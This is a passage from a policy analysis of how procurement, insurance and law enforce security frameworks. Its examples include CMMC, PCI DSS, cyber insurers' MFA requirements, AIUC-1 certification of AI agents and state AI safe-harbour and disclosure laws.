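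On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase. The Pentagon's *About CMMC* says that contractors must still meet NIST 800-171 and assess themselves, and that government teams will assess a selection of them. The department's technology chief, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and said bureaucracy was driving small businesses away from defence work, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*.

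SBA's figures only partly support this argument. SBA put the total cost at about $593,800 for a small firm that needed an outside assessor, against $388,600 for one that assessed itself. If the two kinds of firm are otherwise similar, suspending outside assessment saves only about a third of the cost, because the contractor still has to put the controls in place. But the suspension also removes most of the checking, so a firm willing to report a false score could save much more than a third. SBA's figures are also estimates of how high costs "can reach", from an agency whose job is to speak for small businesses.

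The assessor shortage was a better reason for delay. If honest firms cannot get an assessment in time, they lose contracts and the Pentagon loses suppliers. The Pentagon could have addressed this by requiring assessments first for the contracts where a leak would do the most damage.

Contractors mostly welcomed the suspension. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half supported the pause. This isn't surprising, since five of the seven questions were about cost and administrative burden and the respondents were the people paying. Several industry groups also said the government labelled its sensitive information inconsistently, which led main contractors to impose requirements on suppliers that would never handle any. One of them, the Professional Services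 Council, wanted the government to fix the labelling, "not to postpone or weaken the requirements".

Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's review team outlined short- and medium-term changes to the programme in October. Davies wants it to depend less on assessments made at a single point in time, which would address the weakness that Target's breach exposed. Continuous checks could make CMMC stronger than periodic ones do, but letting contractors score themselves instead would restore the system that failed in 2019.

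Some large defence companies had already gone further than the government. In April 2026 L3Harris Missile Solutions told suppliers handling sensitive information to send proof of certification by 30 July where the main contract required it. Lockheed Martin took a softer approach in July, letting suppliers skip its risk survey if they reported a Level 2 CMMC assessment, even a self-assessment. After the suspension, Elbit Systems of America warned its suppliers that existing requirements for outside assessment might still apply. Private buyers can therefore sustain some demand for certificates after a government drops its own requirement, though they may also accept self-assessments.

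The suspension will probably make the next deadline less effective. About 1,600 organisations had paid for an assessment by June, many presumably expecting that uncertified rivals would soon be unable to bid. Competitors that waited have so far avoided that expense. When the Pentagon next announces a date, more firms will have reason to wait and see whether it keeps to it.

### Card payments

Card networks have more power over shops than either government has over its suppliers, because few retailers can stop taking cards, while a defence contractor can look for civilian customers. Mitch and colleagues describe PCI DSS as a response to widespread fraud in a system where one careless merchant could create losses for everyone else. The networks enforce it through their contracts with acquiring banks, which in turn have contracts with merchants. If a merchant does not comply, the network can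 fine the bank, and the bank can pass the fine on to the merchant.

Visa tightened this system in December 2006. It announced that it would fine American acquiring banks $5,000 to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that had not proved its compliance by deadlines in the autumn and winter of 2007. It also offered up to $20 million in rewards to banks whose merchants complied early. By Visa's count, the share of the largest American merchants that had proved compliance rose from roughly a third at the end of 2006 to about three-quarters a year later.

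The speed of the change suggests that the fines and rewards worked, but merchants also faced other pressure. In January 2007 the retailer TJX disclosed a theft that turned out to involve at least 45 million cards, which must have frightened other retailers. Visa's figures count merchants that had passed an assessment or reported passing one, so they measure certification rather than controls in place.

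Verizon, whose staff assess companies against PCI DSS, reported that most of the organisations it studied in 2019 had failed to maintain full compliance between annual assessments, more than a decade after the fines began. Only 28% met every requirement at an interim check, down from 55% in 2016. An organisation that missed a single requirement counted as failing, so many of the other 72% may have been close. Verizon's figures don't form a single trend with Visa's, because Verizon's clients are a different group from Visa's largest merchants.

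We would expect this from the incentives. The networks' fines in 2007 depended on whether a merchant had proved its compliance by a set date, and a merchant that let its controls slip afterwards was unlikely to pay anything unless criminals got in. The networks could have raised the chance of catching such merchants by paying for surprise checks instead of leaving most of the monitoring to the merchant's bank.

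Visa's experience is nonetheless the best evidence that a buyer or business partner can change behaviour quickly. Visa set a date, fined companies that could put pressure on merchants, and started with the largest firms. The Pentagon also set a date, but its plan reached tens of thousands of small firms before there were enough assessors to check them.

### What governments and companies ask of AI suppliers

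Public buyers have started to write rules for AI, but so far most of these rules cover how an agency uses a system rather than whether its developer holds a safety certificate. In April 2025 the White House budget office told US agencies to include terms in AI contracts on issues such as who owns the data, whether the supplier can train on it and how the agency can switch to a competitor. Agencies must also test AI systems and assess their effects before using them for decisions with serious consequences, and they need information from suppliers to do so.

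A second memorandum, issued in December 2025, requires agencies to write two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", into their contracts for large language models and to obtain basic documentation about the models from suppliers. Neither memorandum makes an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate a condition of sale. The December memorandum does show that a government can easily add a requirement once it is a customer, and that the requirement need not be about preventing accidents.

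Other governments have been cautious. British procurement guidance suggests that departments ask bidders to disclose their use of AI. The European Union has published optional model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI systems. These measures resemble the early, voluntary stage of a security framework more than the Cyber Essentials rule of 2014.

Corporate demand for ISO/IEC 42001 is at a similar stage. Through its supplier programme, Microsoft can require the certificate from suppliers of AI systems for sensitive uses. A few buyers of this size could make certification a routine cost of selling AI to large businesses. But most large British businesses still don't require their suppliers to hold even Cyber Essentials, a much cheaper cybersecurity certificate.

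Mitch and colleagues propose a stronger requirement for AI developers, modelled on FedRAMP. To be authorised to sell to US federal agencies, a developer would have to adopt specified security practices and pass periodic audits by an outside assessor. The requirements would have three tiers, with the strictest for the most sensitive uses, and a developer that fell short could lose its authorisation. The proposal covers only protection against theft and tampering, but a government could use the same method for other AI safeguards.

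Its main weakness is that developers could decline to take part. Mitch and colleagues accept that very strict requirements might deter developers, and they rate the likely levels of security and compliance as medium. They expect a law that covers every developer of high-risk models to do better on both, at a higher cost to industry. These ratings are judgements, since the researchers found too little public data to say which existing regimes produce the best security.

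FedRAMP also had trouble keeping up with demand, and some agencies responded to the delays by using cloud services without authorisation. Buyers that badly need a product are in a poor position to insist on a certificate for it, and agencies that want the newest AI model could be even less patient than those buying cloud services.

### When the buyer wants fewer restrictions

Government purchasing can also push a developer to weaken its safeguards. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to remove the two restrictions.

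In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a risk to the defence supply chain. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

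The Pentagon argued that the law, not a supplier's terms of service, should govern how the armed forces use what they buy. People can reasonably disagree about that, but either way, the developer loses business by keeping a safeguard rather than by lacking one. This makes R, the profit from contracts in the earlier model, negative.

Security frameworks rarely limit what buyers can do with a product. A supplier that installs software updates and requires a second login factor makes its product safer for the buyer. Some AI safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft, work the same way. Others stop customers from doing something they want to do, and we should not expect those customers to demand them. Procurement is therefore a promising way to spread AI security controls but a much less reliable way to spread limits on use.

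### How much frontier developers need the contracts

The direct financial pressure on the largest developers is small. In February 2026, Anthropic reported revenue running at about $14 billion a year. The full $200 million from the Pentagon, even if paid in a single year, would have been only 1.4% of that. A small defence contractor that loses its certificate may have to close, whereas a frontier developer could lose the contract with little effect on its finances.

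The indirect pressure is greater. If the government designates a developer as a supply-chain risk, defence contractors may have to stop using its models in their Pentagon work, and cautious companies may stop using them elsewhere too. Besides money, governments also offer classified information about threats and help with testing. A requirement shared by many large corporate customers would affect far more of a developer's revenue than any one agency's could.

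Smaller firms that build products on frontier models are less able to refuse a demand for certification. If a government or a few large companies required ISO/IEC 42001 certification, many of these firms would need it to keep their main customers, and it would cost them a larger share of their income. They would also have the strongest reason to look for the cheapest auditor.

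## Do insurers enforce security standards?

Since ransomware losses surged around 2020, insurers have enforced a few specific security controls, above all multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity at login. They seldom require a whole framework, and they often take a firm's word that it has the controls. Several large insurers have responded to AI by excluding the risk from coverage, while a few newer companies sell policies tied to an AI standard.

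An insurer has a stronger reason than most customers to check a firm's security, because it pays when the security fails. But insurance weakens the firm's own reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. In the model set out earlier, L is the losses a firm avoids by having controls. If an insurer would pay most of those losses, L shrinks, and the firm has more reason to neglect a control or lie about it. Insurers must more than offset this effect to improve security.

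### How insurers underwrite a cyber policy

Underwriting means deciding whether to cover a firm, at what price and on what terms. The firm usually applies through a broker, who sends the application to several insurers and earns a commission.

*Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* (Woods and Moore, 2020) found that insurers' checks fell well short of asking about everything in a security framework or accepting a certificate instead. The paper draws on interviews with nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market and on earlier research, including a comparison of 24 application forms with two popular security standards. Many forms skipped entire sections of the standards. For larger clients, brokers often replaced the form with a phone call, and some questions went unanswered. *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* (Woods, 2023) quotes a practitioner who described filling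 in the forms as an exercise in "how to lie the least".

An insurer can scan a firm's internet-facing servers for known flaws at almost no cost to the firm, and repeat the scan during the year. By one insurer's own account, this cut ransomware claims by 65% over a few months in 2020. A scan can check only part of a framework, because it can't show whether staff need a second factor to reach an internal server or whether the backups work.

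Insurers could reward certified firms with a discount, but in US regulatory filings that Woods and Moore cite, 45% of insurers' pricing formulas ignored security altogether. One underwriter told them that accreditation to a standard did not earn a "massive discount". *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that insurers now offer up to 25% off for excellent security. Even that may save most firms little. Americans held about 4 million cyber policies in 2020 and paid $2.75 billion for them, or roughly $690 each, so a 25% discount on the average policy would have been worth about $170 a year. Large companies would save more because they pay far higher premiums, but their security controls also cost more.

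**Exclusions and conditions.** Insurers could write policies that withdraw cover if a firm lets its security controls lapse, but Woods and Moore found such terms "mysteriously absent". Chubb, a large insurer, has since introduced a clause that increases the policyholder's share of a loss if it has left a known flaw unfixed for 46 days, with further increases after 90, 180 and 365 days. The clause enforces one control, fixing known flaws, throughout the policy year and avoids an all-or-nothing dispute over whether security was "reasonable".

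**Claims.** An insurer can refuse to pay a firm that misdescribed its security. In an early case, Columbia Casualty denied a claim from the hospital group Cottage Health, alleging that the group had used factory-default settings and software too old to receive security updates. Insurers rarely do this, because a reputation for refusing claims drives away customers and annoys brokers. Woods cites a survey of 5,600 IT professionals in which insurers had paid at least some of the costs in 98% of incidents.

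### What changed when ransomware losses rose

For two decades insurers could make money without knowing much about security. A former AIG executive called the risk model behind the company's first cyber policy "a complete guess", but AIG paid out only about 10% of the premiums it collected. The profits attracted competitors, and prices fell in real terms from 2008 to 2018. Insurers that asked hard questions about security lost business to those that didn't. The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 changed little. In a survey of 395 insurance professionals that year, only 15% said such events had affected underwriting moderately or significantly.

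Ransomware then made careless underwriting expensive. By 2020, three of the four largest American cyber insurers were losing money on cyber cover, according to Woods. A broker quoted by Sophos, a security vendor, said that in September 2021 prices were up 128% on average and the amount of cover on offer was down 23%. Workplace Privacy Report (2022) noted that firms were struggling to buy even $10 million of cover and that insurers might no longer use three-question applications.

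Insurers also began to require multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection and response, software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack, according to Insurance Journal's *SMBs Are Struggling to Get Cyber Insurance* (2022). The new ransomware forms also cover topics such as backups, remote access, email security and staff training, according to RPS, an insurance broker.

Insurers ask for specific controls rather than whole frameworks. Marsh McLennan Agency's *12 Security Controls Recommended by Cyber Insurers* lists a dozen, whereas NIST 800-171 has 110 requirements. A short list suits insurers because they can ask about each item in one question and compare the answers with later claims. They learn less from an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate because each certified firm chooses its own controls. Cyber Essentials, with its bundled insurance and disputed 92% claims figure, is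 a partial exception, but it is also a short list.

The evidence that firms responded comes mostly from surveys. In a survey of more than 650 decision makers by the broker Marsh and Microsoft, 41% said insurers' demands had influenced their decisions to add or strengthen controls (Insurance News, *Insurer demands on cyber protocols lift security*). But Marsh sells insurance and Microsoft sells security software, so both may benefit from this finding, and respondents did not say how much they had changed or whether they would have made the changes anyway. A count of firms with working multi-factor authentication before and after insurers' demands would be better evidence.

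Prices have fallen since the third quarter of 2023, according to S&P Global, but insurers have mostly kept their main security requirements. Double Octopus' *No MFA, No Policy* quotes a British broker who said in August 2026 that insurers would once have offered terms to a firm without MFA, but that their response was now "probably an outright no". Double Octopus sells login software, so it has an interest in this message, but S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* also finds that insurers have generally kept enforcing security requirements.

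PLUS's *A Softening Cyber Market That Can't Last* (2025) is more pessimistic and warns that many insurers are drifting away from underwriting discipline. Its examples are underpricing and taking on too much risk, but an insurer can do both while still requiring MFA. Insurers are more likely to stop adding security requirements than to drop existing ones. An industry specialist quoted in Insurance Business' *Why this soft market could be the most dangerous yet for cyber* did not see controls "regressing", but said they were not keeping up with AI-driven threats.

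### Travelers against International Control Services

An insurer's security requirements are only as effective as its checks that firms meet them. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, bought a $1 million cyber policy from the insurer Travelers in April 2022. As part of the application, the company's chief executive had to sign a form about its use of MFA, according to JD Supra. Ransomware hit the company in May, apparently for the second time in two years, according to Reed Smith (2022).

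According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, Travelers investigated after the attack and concluded that ICS had used MFA only to protect its firewall, not its server and other systems. In July, Travelers asked a federal court to cancel the policy. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) said the filing might be one of the first of its kind. Within two months, the two companies agreed that the policy was "null and void, from its inception", according to Insurance Journal (2022), so ICS had no cover for the attack. Because they settled, no court decided whether the statement was false, or whether it was a lie or a misunderstanding.

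The case shows that an insurer may punish a false answer severely but may not look for one until a claim arrives. An outside scan might not have helped, since the firewall was the part ICS had protected.

If insurers check a firm's answers only after an attack, q, the chance of being caught, is very small. Suppose a firm has a 3% chance each year of an attack that costs $1 million, all of it insured, and the insurer discovers the false answer and cancels the policy after one attack in ten. The expected penalty for lying is 0.03 × 0.1 × $1 million, or $3,000 a year. Protecting every server with MFA could easily cost more than that. If the insurer cancelled the policy after every attack, the expected penalty would be $30,000 a year. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why one well-publicised case probably frightened firms more than the real odds justified.

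### The case against relying on insurers

Woods and Moore concluded that cyber insurance was "a weak form of governance", mainly because insurers were competing for business. Brokers steered applicants to the insurers with the easiest application process, and many underwriters privately wanted a tougher market so they could ask harder questions. *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (Nurse and colleagues, 2020) likewise found that the need to win business could outweigh the ideal underwriting decision. The card networks avoided this problem by writing one standard together and making every bank enforce it. Insurers would probably break competition law if they tried to do the same.

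Poor data is another reason to doubt that insurers enforce security standards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, point out that firms did not report many attacks and that attackers change their methods, so last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's. Without good data, most insurers set prices by a firm's revenue and industry, so better security won't lower the firm's premium. Insurers in the United States have also made the data worse by often putting lawyers in charge of investigating attacks. They do this to keep the findings out of court, but it distorts the record of what went wrong.

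Low coverage restricts the discounts insurers can offer, even when they have good data. Trout and colleagues report that insurance pays only 28% of an insured firm's losses in the average breach. If a control would prevent $10,000 of losses a year, it would save the insurer $2,800, which is the most the insurer could afford to give as a discount. The firm would gain that discount plus the $7,200 of losses it would have borne itself. An uninsured firm would gain the same $10,000 from the control, so the largest affordable discount only cancels out the moral hazard that the insurance created.

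An insurer can afford to spend more on one firm's security controls if they also protect the insurer's other policyholders, as a fireproof roof protects the neighbours. This could matter for computer viruses that spread between firms, though none of the underwriters Woods and Moore interviewed mentioned it.

Trout (2026) replies on the insurers' side in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though he did the research before joining. He argues that cyber insurers have started to overcome their information problem by continuously scanning policyholders' systems, and that their agreement on MFA shows they can find controls that last. He adds that even crude pricing helps somewhat, because companies pay more when they take on more risky activity.

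Trout and colleagues also report that over four years, losses at insured German businesses rose by about 70%, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. This comparison has the same selection problem as the Cyber Essentials data. They also report that in 2020 the gap in loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) between the best and worst quarters of large American cyber insurers widened from 53 to 74 percentage points, which they attribute to better underwriting. But sorting insurers by their results guarantees a gap, and a bad year would widen it even if the differences were mostly luck.

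The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The critics are right about the period before 2020 and about most controls since then. MFA is a success, but one that took heavy losses to achieve. Trout accepts that AI insurance will not work well without help from public policy.

### Excluding AI

Most insurance policies were written before anyone worried about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Many policies may therefore cover harms caused by AI without mentioning them. Trout and colleagues say that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from this unstated coverage, so nobody had priced it.

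Insurers have begun to remove that cover. The Insurance Services Office, an American company that drafts standard policy wording, issued optional generative AI exclusions for use in general liability policies from January 2026. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and other insurers filed their own, and US regulators have approved more than 80% of such exclusions.

Tech Policy Press suggests that this retreat could make AI safer, just as insurers' nervousness about cyberattacks helped to spread MFA. The comparison is only partly right, because insurers spread MFA by offering cover to firms that had it. A blanket exclusion treats careful and careless firms alike, so firms save nothing on insurance by adopting a standard. The exclusion does leave firms bearing their own losses, which restores L, and it may push some to look for separate AI cover with conditions attached.

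### AIUC-1 and its auditors

A few insurers and start-ups now sell such cover, with limits of up to $50 million. AIUC has gone furthest in tying cover to a standard. In 2025 it launched AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, together with audits and liability insurance (Insurance Journal, 2025). Its founder told Fortune (2025) that an insurer can often make a company fix specific problems before granting it a certificate.

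ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became the first company with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1 certification, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls, and AIUC requires a yearly audit and tests the agent itself every quarter. These requirements make AIUC-1 more like Cyber Essentials Plus than ISO/IEC 42001. For example, AIUC-1 prescribes specific safeguards against hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), which ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention.

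AIUC accredits the auditors itself. It authorised the first, Schellman, in February (Schellman, 2026). Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC also writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. No outside body confirms that the auditors are competent. The vendor chooses and pays its auditor, which carries the risks described earlier, and decides which of its agents to certify. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so vendors have considerable freedom to decide what counts as one.

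AIUC's founders say they would lose money if certified agents caused harm. If AIUC does bear those losses, it has a better incentive than an ordinary auditor. But Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* cites media reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. If another company pays most of the claims, AIUC could profit from certifying more agents while its partner carries most of the risk. The partner would then have a reason to check AIUC's work. Buyers should ask which company pays the claims and whether it has tested any certified agents itself.

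### Why insurers struggle to price an AI catastrophe

Insurance works best when many firms face separate risks. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer should expect about ten a year, and it will get more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500. Now suppose all the firms use the same AI model, and its failure would cause all of them to claim at once. Each firm's risk is still 1%, but in any year the insurer owes either nothing or $10 billion.

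| | Independent claims | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Funds needed to pay in all but the worst 1 year in 500 | about $200 million | $10 billion |
| Yearly cost of those funds, if investors want 8% | $16 million | $800 million |
| Price per firm, before expenses and profit | $116,000 | $900,000 |

The average loss is the same, but the shared cause makes cover nearly eight times as expensive. Three companies supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use, according to Trout and colleagues, so failures with a shared cause are a realistic worry. They advise insurers to exclude such failures from cover for now.

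The example also assumes that the insurer knows the 1% chance, which it doesn't for a catastrophe that has never happened. Ten years without one would still be consistent, at the usual 5% threshold, with a yearly chance as high as 26%. For a $50 billion loss, the average yearly cost could then be anywhere from almost nothing to $13 billion. Tests can show how often a model gives dangerous instructions, but not how often someone would use them to cause a disaster.

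Trout points to nuclear power as evidence that insurers can cope with very little data. They estimated one serious incident every 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while a government report estimated one every 20,000. This is encouraging, but an insurer that trusted the government's estimate would have charged about a fiftieth of the right price. Nuclear insurers also had years to inspect reactors that changed slowly.

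Trout proposes that AI developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, as nuclear operators did. Each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to demand good safeguards from them. He expects that without such an arrangement, the richest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Self-insured developers have no outside underwriter, so insurers are more likely to enforce standards on the smaller companies that build products with those developers' models.

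## How does law turn a voluntary framework into a duty?

Lawmakers can order firms to follow a framework, protect firms that follow it from lawsuits, or make firms disclose whether they use it. Courts can also treat a framework as evidence of reasonable care when no statute mentions it. A direct order is the strongest method if someone checks whether firms obey. Legal protection works only if a court can tell who has followed the framework, which is difficult with NIST's frameworks. American states have tried several of these methods for AI, while the federal government has put heavy pressure on frontier developers through a scheme it calls voluntary.

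### Direct orders and the electricity grid

In 1965 a power failure in Ontario cut off electricity to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. Mitch and colleagues describe how the investigation led to voluntary reliability standards and an industry body to oversee them, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Some companies did not fully follow the standards, and NERC had no power to enforce them. It asked for that power. After the grid's largest blackout, in 2003, Congress passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which let NERC penalise companies that broke the standards.

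Industry bodies rarely ask for binding rules, but utilities had a good reason to. They share power when demand is high, and one that neglects its equipment can cause its neighbours' systems to fail. A careful utility could not prevent those losses by spending more on its own controls, so it stood to gain from a rule that bound every utility, including itself.

The industry still drafts the standards, but the federal government approves and enforces them. Letting the industry draft them draws on people who understand the grid, though it may also keep the rules lenient. Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found the cybersecurity rules did not fully cover the practices a leading standards organisation recommends.

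A legal requirement changes a firm's decision by making it costly to do nothing. Suppose controls would cost a firm $100,000 a year more than they save it. Under a voluntary framework, the firm won't adopt them. If a law fines firms $1 million for not having them, complying saves the firm money only if its chance of being caught each year is above 10%. If inspectors visit one firm in 20 each year and always find the violation, the expected fine is $50,000, so breaking the law is still cheaper.

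Regulators often have too few inspectors. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of investigators enforcing HIPAA, the US health privacy law, fell by 30%, and at one point there were only 60, while incidents and complaints rose substantially. Legal authority can also lapse. About 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site, but the law authorizing the security rules for those sites expired in 2023, so the responsible agency can no longer enforce them.

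### Ohio's safe harbour

Ohio's 2018 Data Protection Act takes a gentler approach. It gives a business a defence against data-breach lawsuits if the business maintains and follows a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. This kind of limited protection from liability is called a safe harbour. Choi notes that the first three of the six frameworks on Ohio's list are NIST's. Some regulated businesses can qualify by following their own industry's rules instead. According to a lawyer Choi cites, the Act was the first American law to offer firms this kind of incentive.

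The protection is the D in the earlier model of a firm's decision, and its value depends on how likely a lawsuit is and how reliably the defence works. Suppose a firm has a 2% chance each year of a breach that leads to a $500,000 lawsuit. A defence that always worked would be worth $10,000 a year, and one that worked half the time $5,000. If the firm's controls cost $8,000 a year more than they save in other losses, the firm would adopt them to get the reliable defence but not the unreliable one.

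A safe harbour also gives the firm less reason to do anything beyond the framework. A firm might buy an extra control to prevent harm to customers if it expected them to sue, but the harm costs the firm much less once it has a secure defence.

It is hard to tell whether the law led more Ohio firms to adopt a framework, because there was no reliable count of NIST users beforehand. Researchers could compare the controls at similar firms in Ohio and neighbouring states, before and after the law. They would have to measure the controls directly, because a safe harbour gives firms a reason to claim they follow a framework.

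### Can a court tell who followed a NIST framework?

Choi argues that law can't turn NIST's voluntary frameworks into a duty, because they set no minimum. A firm using the Cybersecurity Framework describes its current protections and then picks the ones it wants to have. One item advises firms to fix newly discovered vulnerabilities or document them as "accepted risks". The more detailed controls behind that item let each firm decide which metrics to use, how often to check for problems and how quickly to fix them.

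Suppose two firms learn of the same flaw in their software. One fixes it within a week, while the other records that it accepts the risk and leaves it unfixed for six months. Both can say they follow the framework. An Ohio court would have to decide whether the slower firm's programme "reasonably conforms", so the judge would still have to decide what is reasonable, which the safe harbour was supposed to settle.

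The framework's four tiers of readiness don't solve the problem. NIST says they are not levels of maturity, and Choi points out that two firms in the same tier may have very different protections. He also finds no clear evidence that firms ignoring the framework have worse outcomes, so he doubts that a court could even treat ignoring it as proof of carelessness.

He traces this looseness to NIST's earlier failures. A 1965 law required the agency to write uniform computing standards for the federal government. By the mid-1980s it had published more than 120, each of which typically took three to five years. NIST invested heavily in standards for the programming language COBOL, but buyers and sellers moved to newer languages such as C. Its standard for documenting software had to cover so many kinds of project that it left most decisions to each project. The agency has since withdrawn nearly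 all of these standards.

Encryption was the main exception. NIST ran an open competition for a new encryption method and published the winner in 2001, which then came into wide use. It has also certified that particular products encrypt data correctly. Choi concludes that NIST can standardise a narrow technical task but not the quality of software in general, because experts disagree about how to achieve it. Without a consensus among experts, no other agency could write that broader standard either.

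Some legal scholars think there is enough consensus for courts to use. McGeveran, whom Choi quotes, argues that NIST's framework and the industry's own standards broadly agree on the core of a duty to protect data. Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis found that state laws were converging on NIST's framework combined with 20 specific controls from the Center for Internet Security. Tschider, whose view is closer to Choi's, warns that courts will have "great difficulty" using flexible standards to decide whether a firm's security was reasonable.

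Both sides have a point, because experts can agree on which topics matter without agreeing on how much a firm must do about each. Almost every framework includes fixing known vulnerabilities, but a judge can't determine from that whether six months is too long to take. The list of specific controls is more helpful on such questions than NIST's framework. Insurers' demand for a second login factor is also evidence of agreement on at least one control.

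Choi's argument is therefore stronger against laws that protect a firm simply for following a NIST framework than against using the framework as one piece of evidence. A court can hear from experts about what similar firms do, and it doesn't need a number from NIST to conclude that a firm that never looked for vulnerabilities was careless.

Bambauer and Teplinsky suggest reversing the safe harbour. Lawmakers would list the worst practices and make developers automatically liable for them. People may agree more easily on what is unacceptable than on what is good enough, and a firm would struggle to satisfy such a rule with paperwork.

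### Courts acting without a statute

A person who sues a company for negligence must show that it failed to take reasonable care, and courts have long accepted industry standards as evidence of what reasonable care means. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* cites a 2012 decision in which a federal court in Florida treated advisory guidelines as relevant to the standard of care, but not conclusive. When someone claims that a product was defective, most states let the jury hear whether the maker followed industry standards, but a minority do not.

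Following a standard can also help a company avoid punitive damages, which courts add to punish bad conduct. But courts have rejected this defence when a manufacturer resisted a safer design to save money, or knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn people or fix it. This partly answers the worry about safe harbours, because a company that knows its product is dangerous can't rely on having met the standard.

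Fryc concludes that the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are becoming "de facto legal requirements". He may be right, but so far the evidence is mostly analogy. The decisions he cites on the standard of care date from 2000 and 2012, well before either AI standard existed. People have begun to sue chatbot makers, claiming that the products were defective, and those cases may show how much weight judges give to the new standards.

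In the meantime, a developer has to guess whether courts will treat a framework as the minimum. If it expects them to, ignoring the framework raises its expected losses from lawsuits. But publicly adopting the framework is also risky, because a person injured by the product can point to every promise the developer failed to keep. A cautious lawyer may recommend adopting the framework while promising as little as possible.

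### State AI laws

States have put the same methods into their AI laws. Fryc compares five, which give the same outside standards quite different legal effects.

| State | What the law does with outside standards | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Gives a defence to firms that comply with NIST's AI framework or another recognised one | Safe harbour |
| California | Makes frontier developers disclose whether, and how far, they use national, international and industry standards | Disclosure |
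| New York | Makes developers disclose how they "handle" outside standards | Disclosure |
| Montana | Makes firms that use AI in critical infrastructure adopt a risk framework that considers outside standards | Limited order |
| Colorado (original version) | Made firms that use AI run a risk programme in line with NIST's AI framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar standard, and gave a defence to those that followed one | Order and safe harbour |

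The Texas law has the weakness Choi found in Ohio's, probably to a greater degree. Organisations using NIST's AI framework are meant to govern, map, measure and manage their risks, but they choose both the measurements and the acceptable level of risk. The framework covers topics ranging from safety and privacy to fairness and explainability, and experts agree much less about these than about updating software. A company could choose an easy test, pass it and claim the defence. Because Texas also accepts other recognised frameworks, a company can look for the least demanding one.

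Newer bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would require more. To gain protection from product liability lawsuits, a developer would have to test its system and file a data sheet with the state attorney general covering the system's intended uses, its training data, the foreseeable risks and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Officials could then compare this record with what happened later. But the tests would only have to match "industry best practices", so a developer could meet the standard with weak tests if its competitors' tests were equally weak. Companies that use AI systems but don't develop them would need only a risk management framework that draws on outside standards.

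The bills also differ on who decides which standards count. A New York bill would let the attorney general name alternatives to NIST's framework. Most of the others leave this open, so companies would learn the answer only when a court rejected their choice.

**California and New York.** A disclosure law doesn't require a developer to follow any standard, so a California developer could comply by truthfully disclosing that it uses none. The law affects behaviour only if customers, investors or officials read the disclosures and react. A specific public statement is easier to check than a vague assurance, and employees can point to it if they know it is untrue. The law therefore makes false claims riskier, but it also gives developers a reason to write vaguely.

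Disclosure also makes uptake easier to measure than it has been for NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. California's law lets researchers read what each covered developer claims, though this measures claimed use rather than the controls in place.

Colorado's original law was the first in the country to require firms that use AI to adopt a risk programme in line with outside standards. It also gave developers and users of AI a defence against the state attorney general if they followed such a standard. The law would have created a market for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, because a certificate is a convenient way to show that a programme matches the standard. The record of ISO/IEC 27001 suggests that many of those certificates might have reflected good paperwork more than safe systems.

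The state's AI policy working group later proposed revisions that removed the references to outside standards. Under those revisions, a company that bought an audit because of the original law would benefit less from it. Like the Pentagon's suspension of outside assessments, such a change gives firms a reason to wait before spending money on the next requirement.

**Federal pre-emption.** Congress can override state laws, and the Trump administration wants it to do so on AI. Morrison Foerster (2025) reports that an executive order of 11 December 2025 told White House advisers to work with Congress on a uniform federal AI policy that would replace state rules. The administration followed with recommendations for such a policy in March 2026, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026).

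An executive order can't repeal a state's law, but the prospect of federal pre-emption weakens the law's incentives. A developer that sees an even chance of Congress removing a state's duties and defences within two years will value a safe harbour less and see less risk in delaying compliance. A federal law could instead strengthen the incentives by setting one clear national standard. The effect on safety would depend on what replaced the state rules.

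### When the government calls it voluntary

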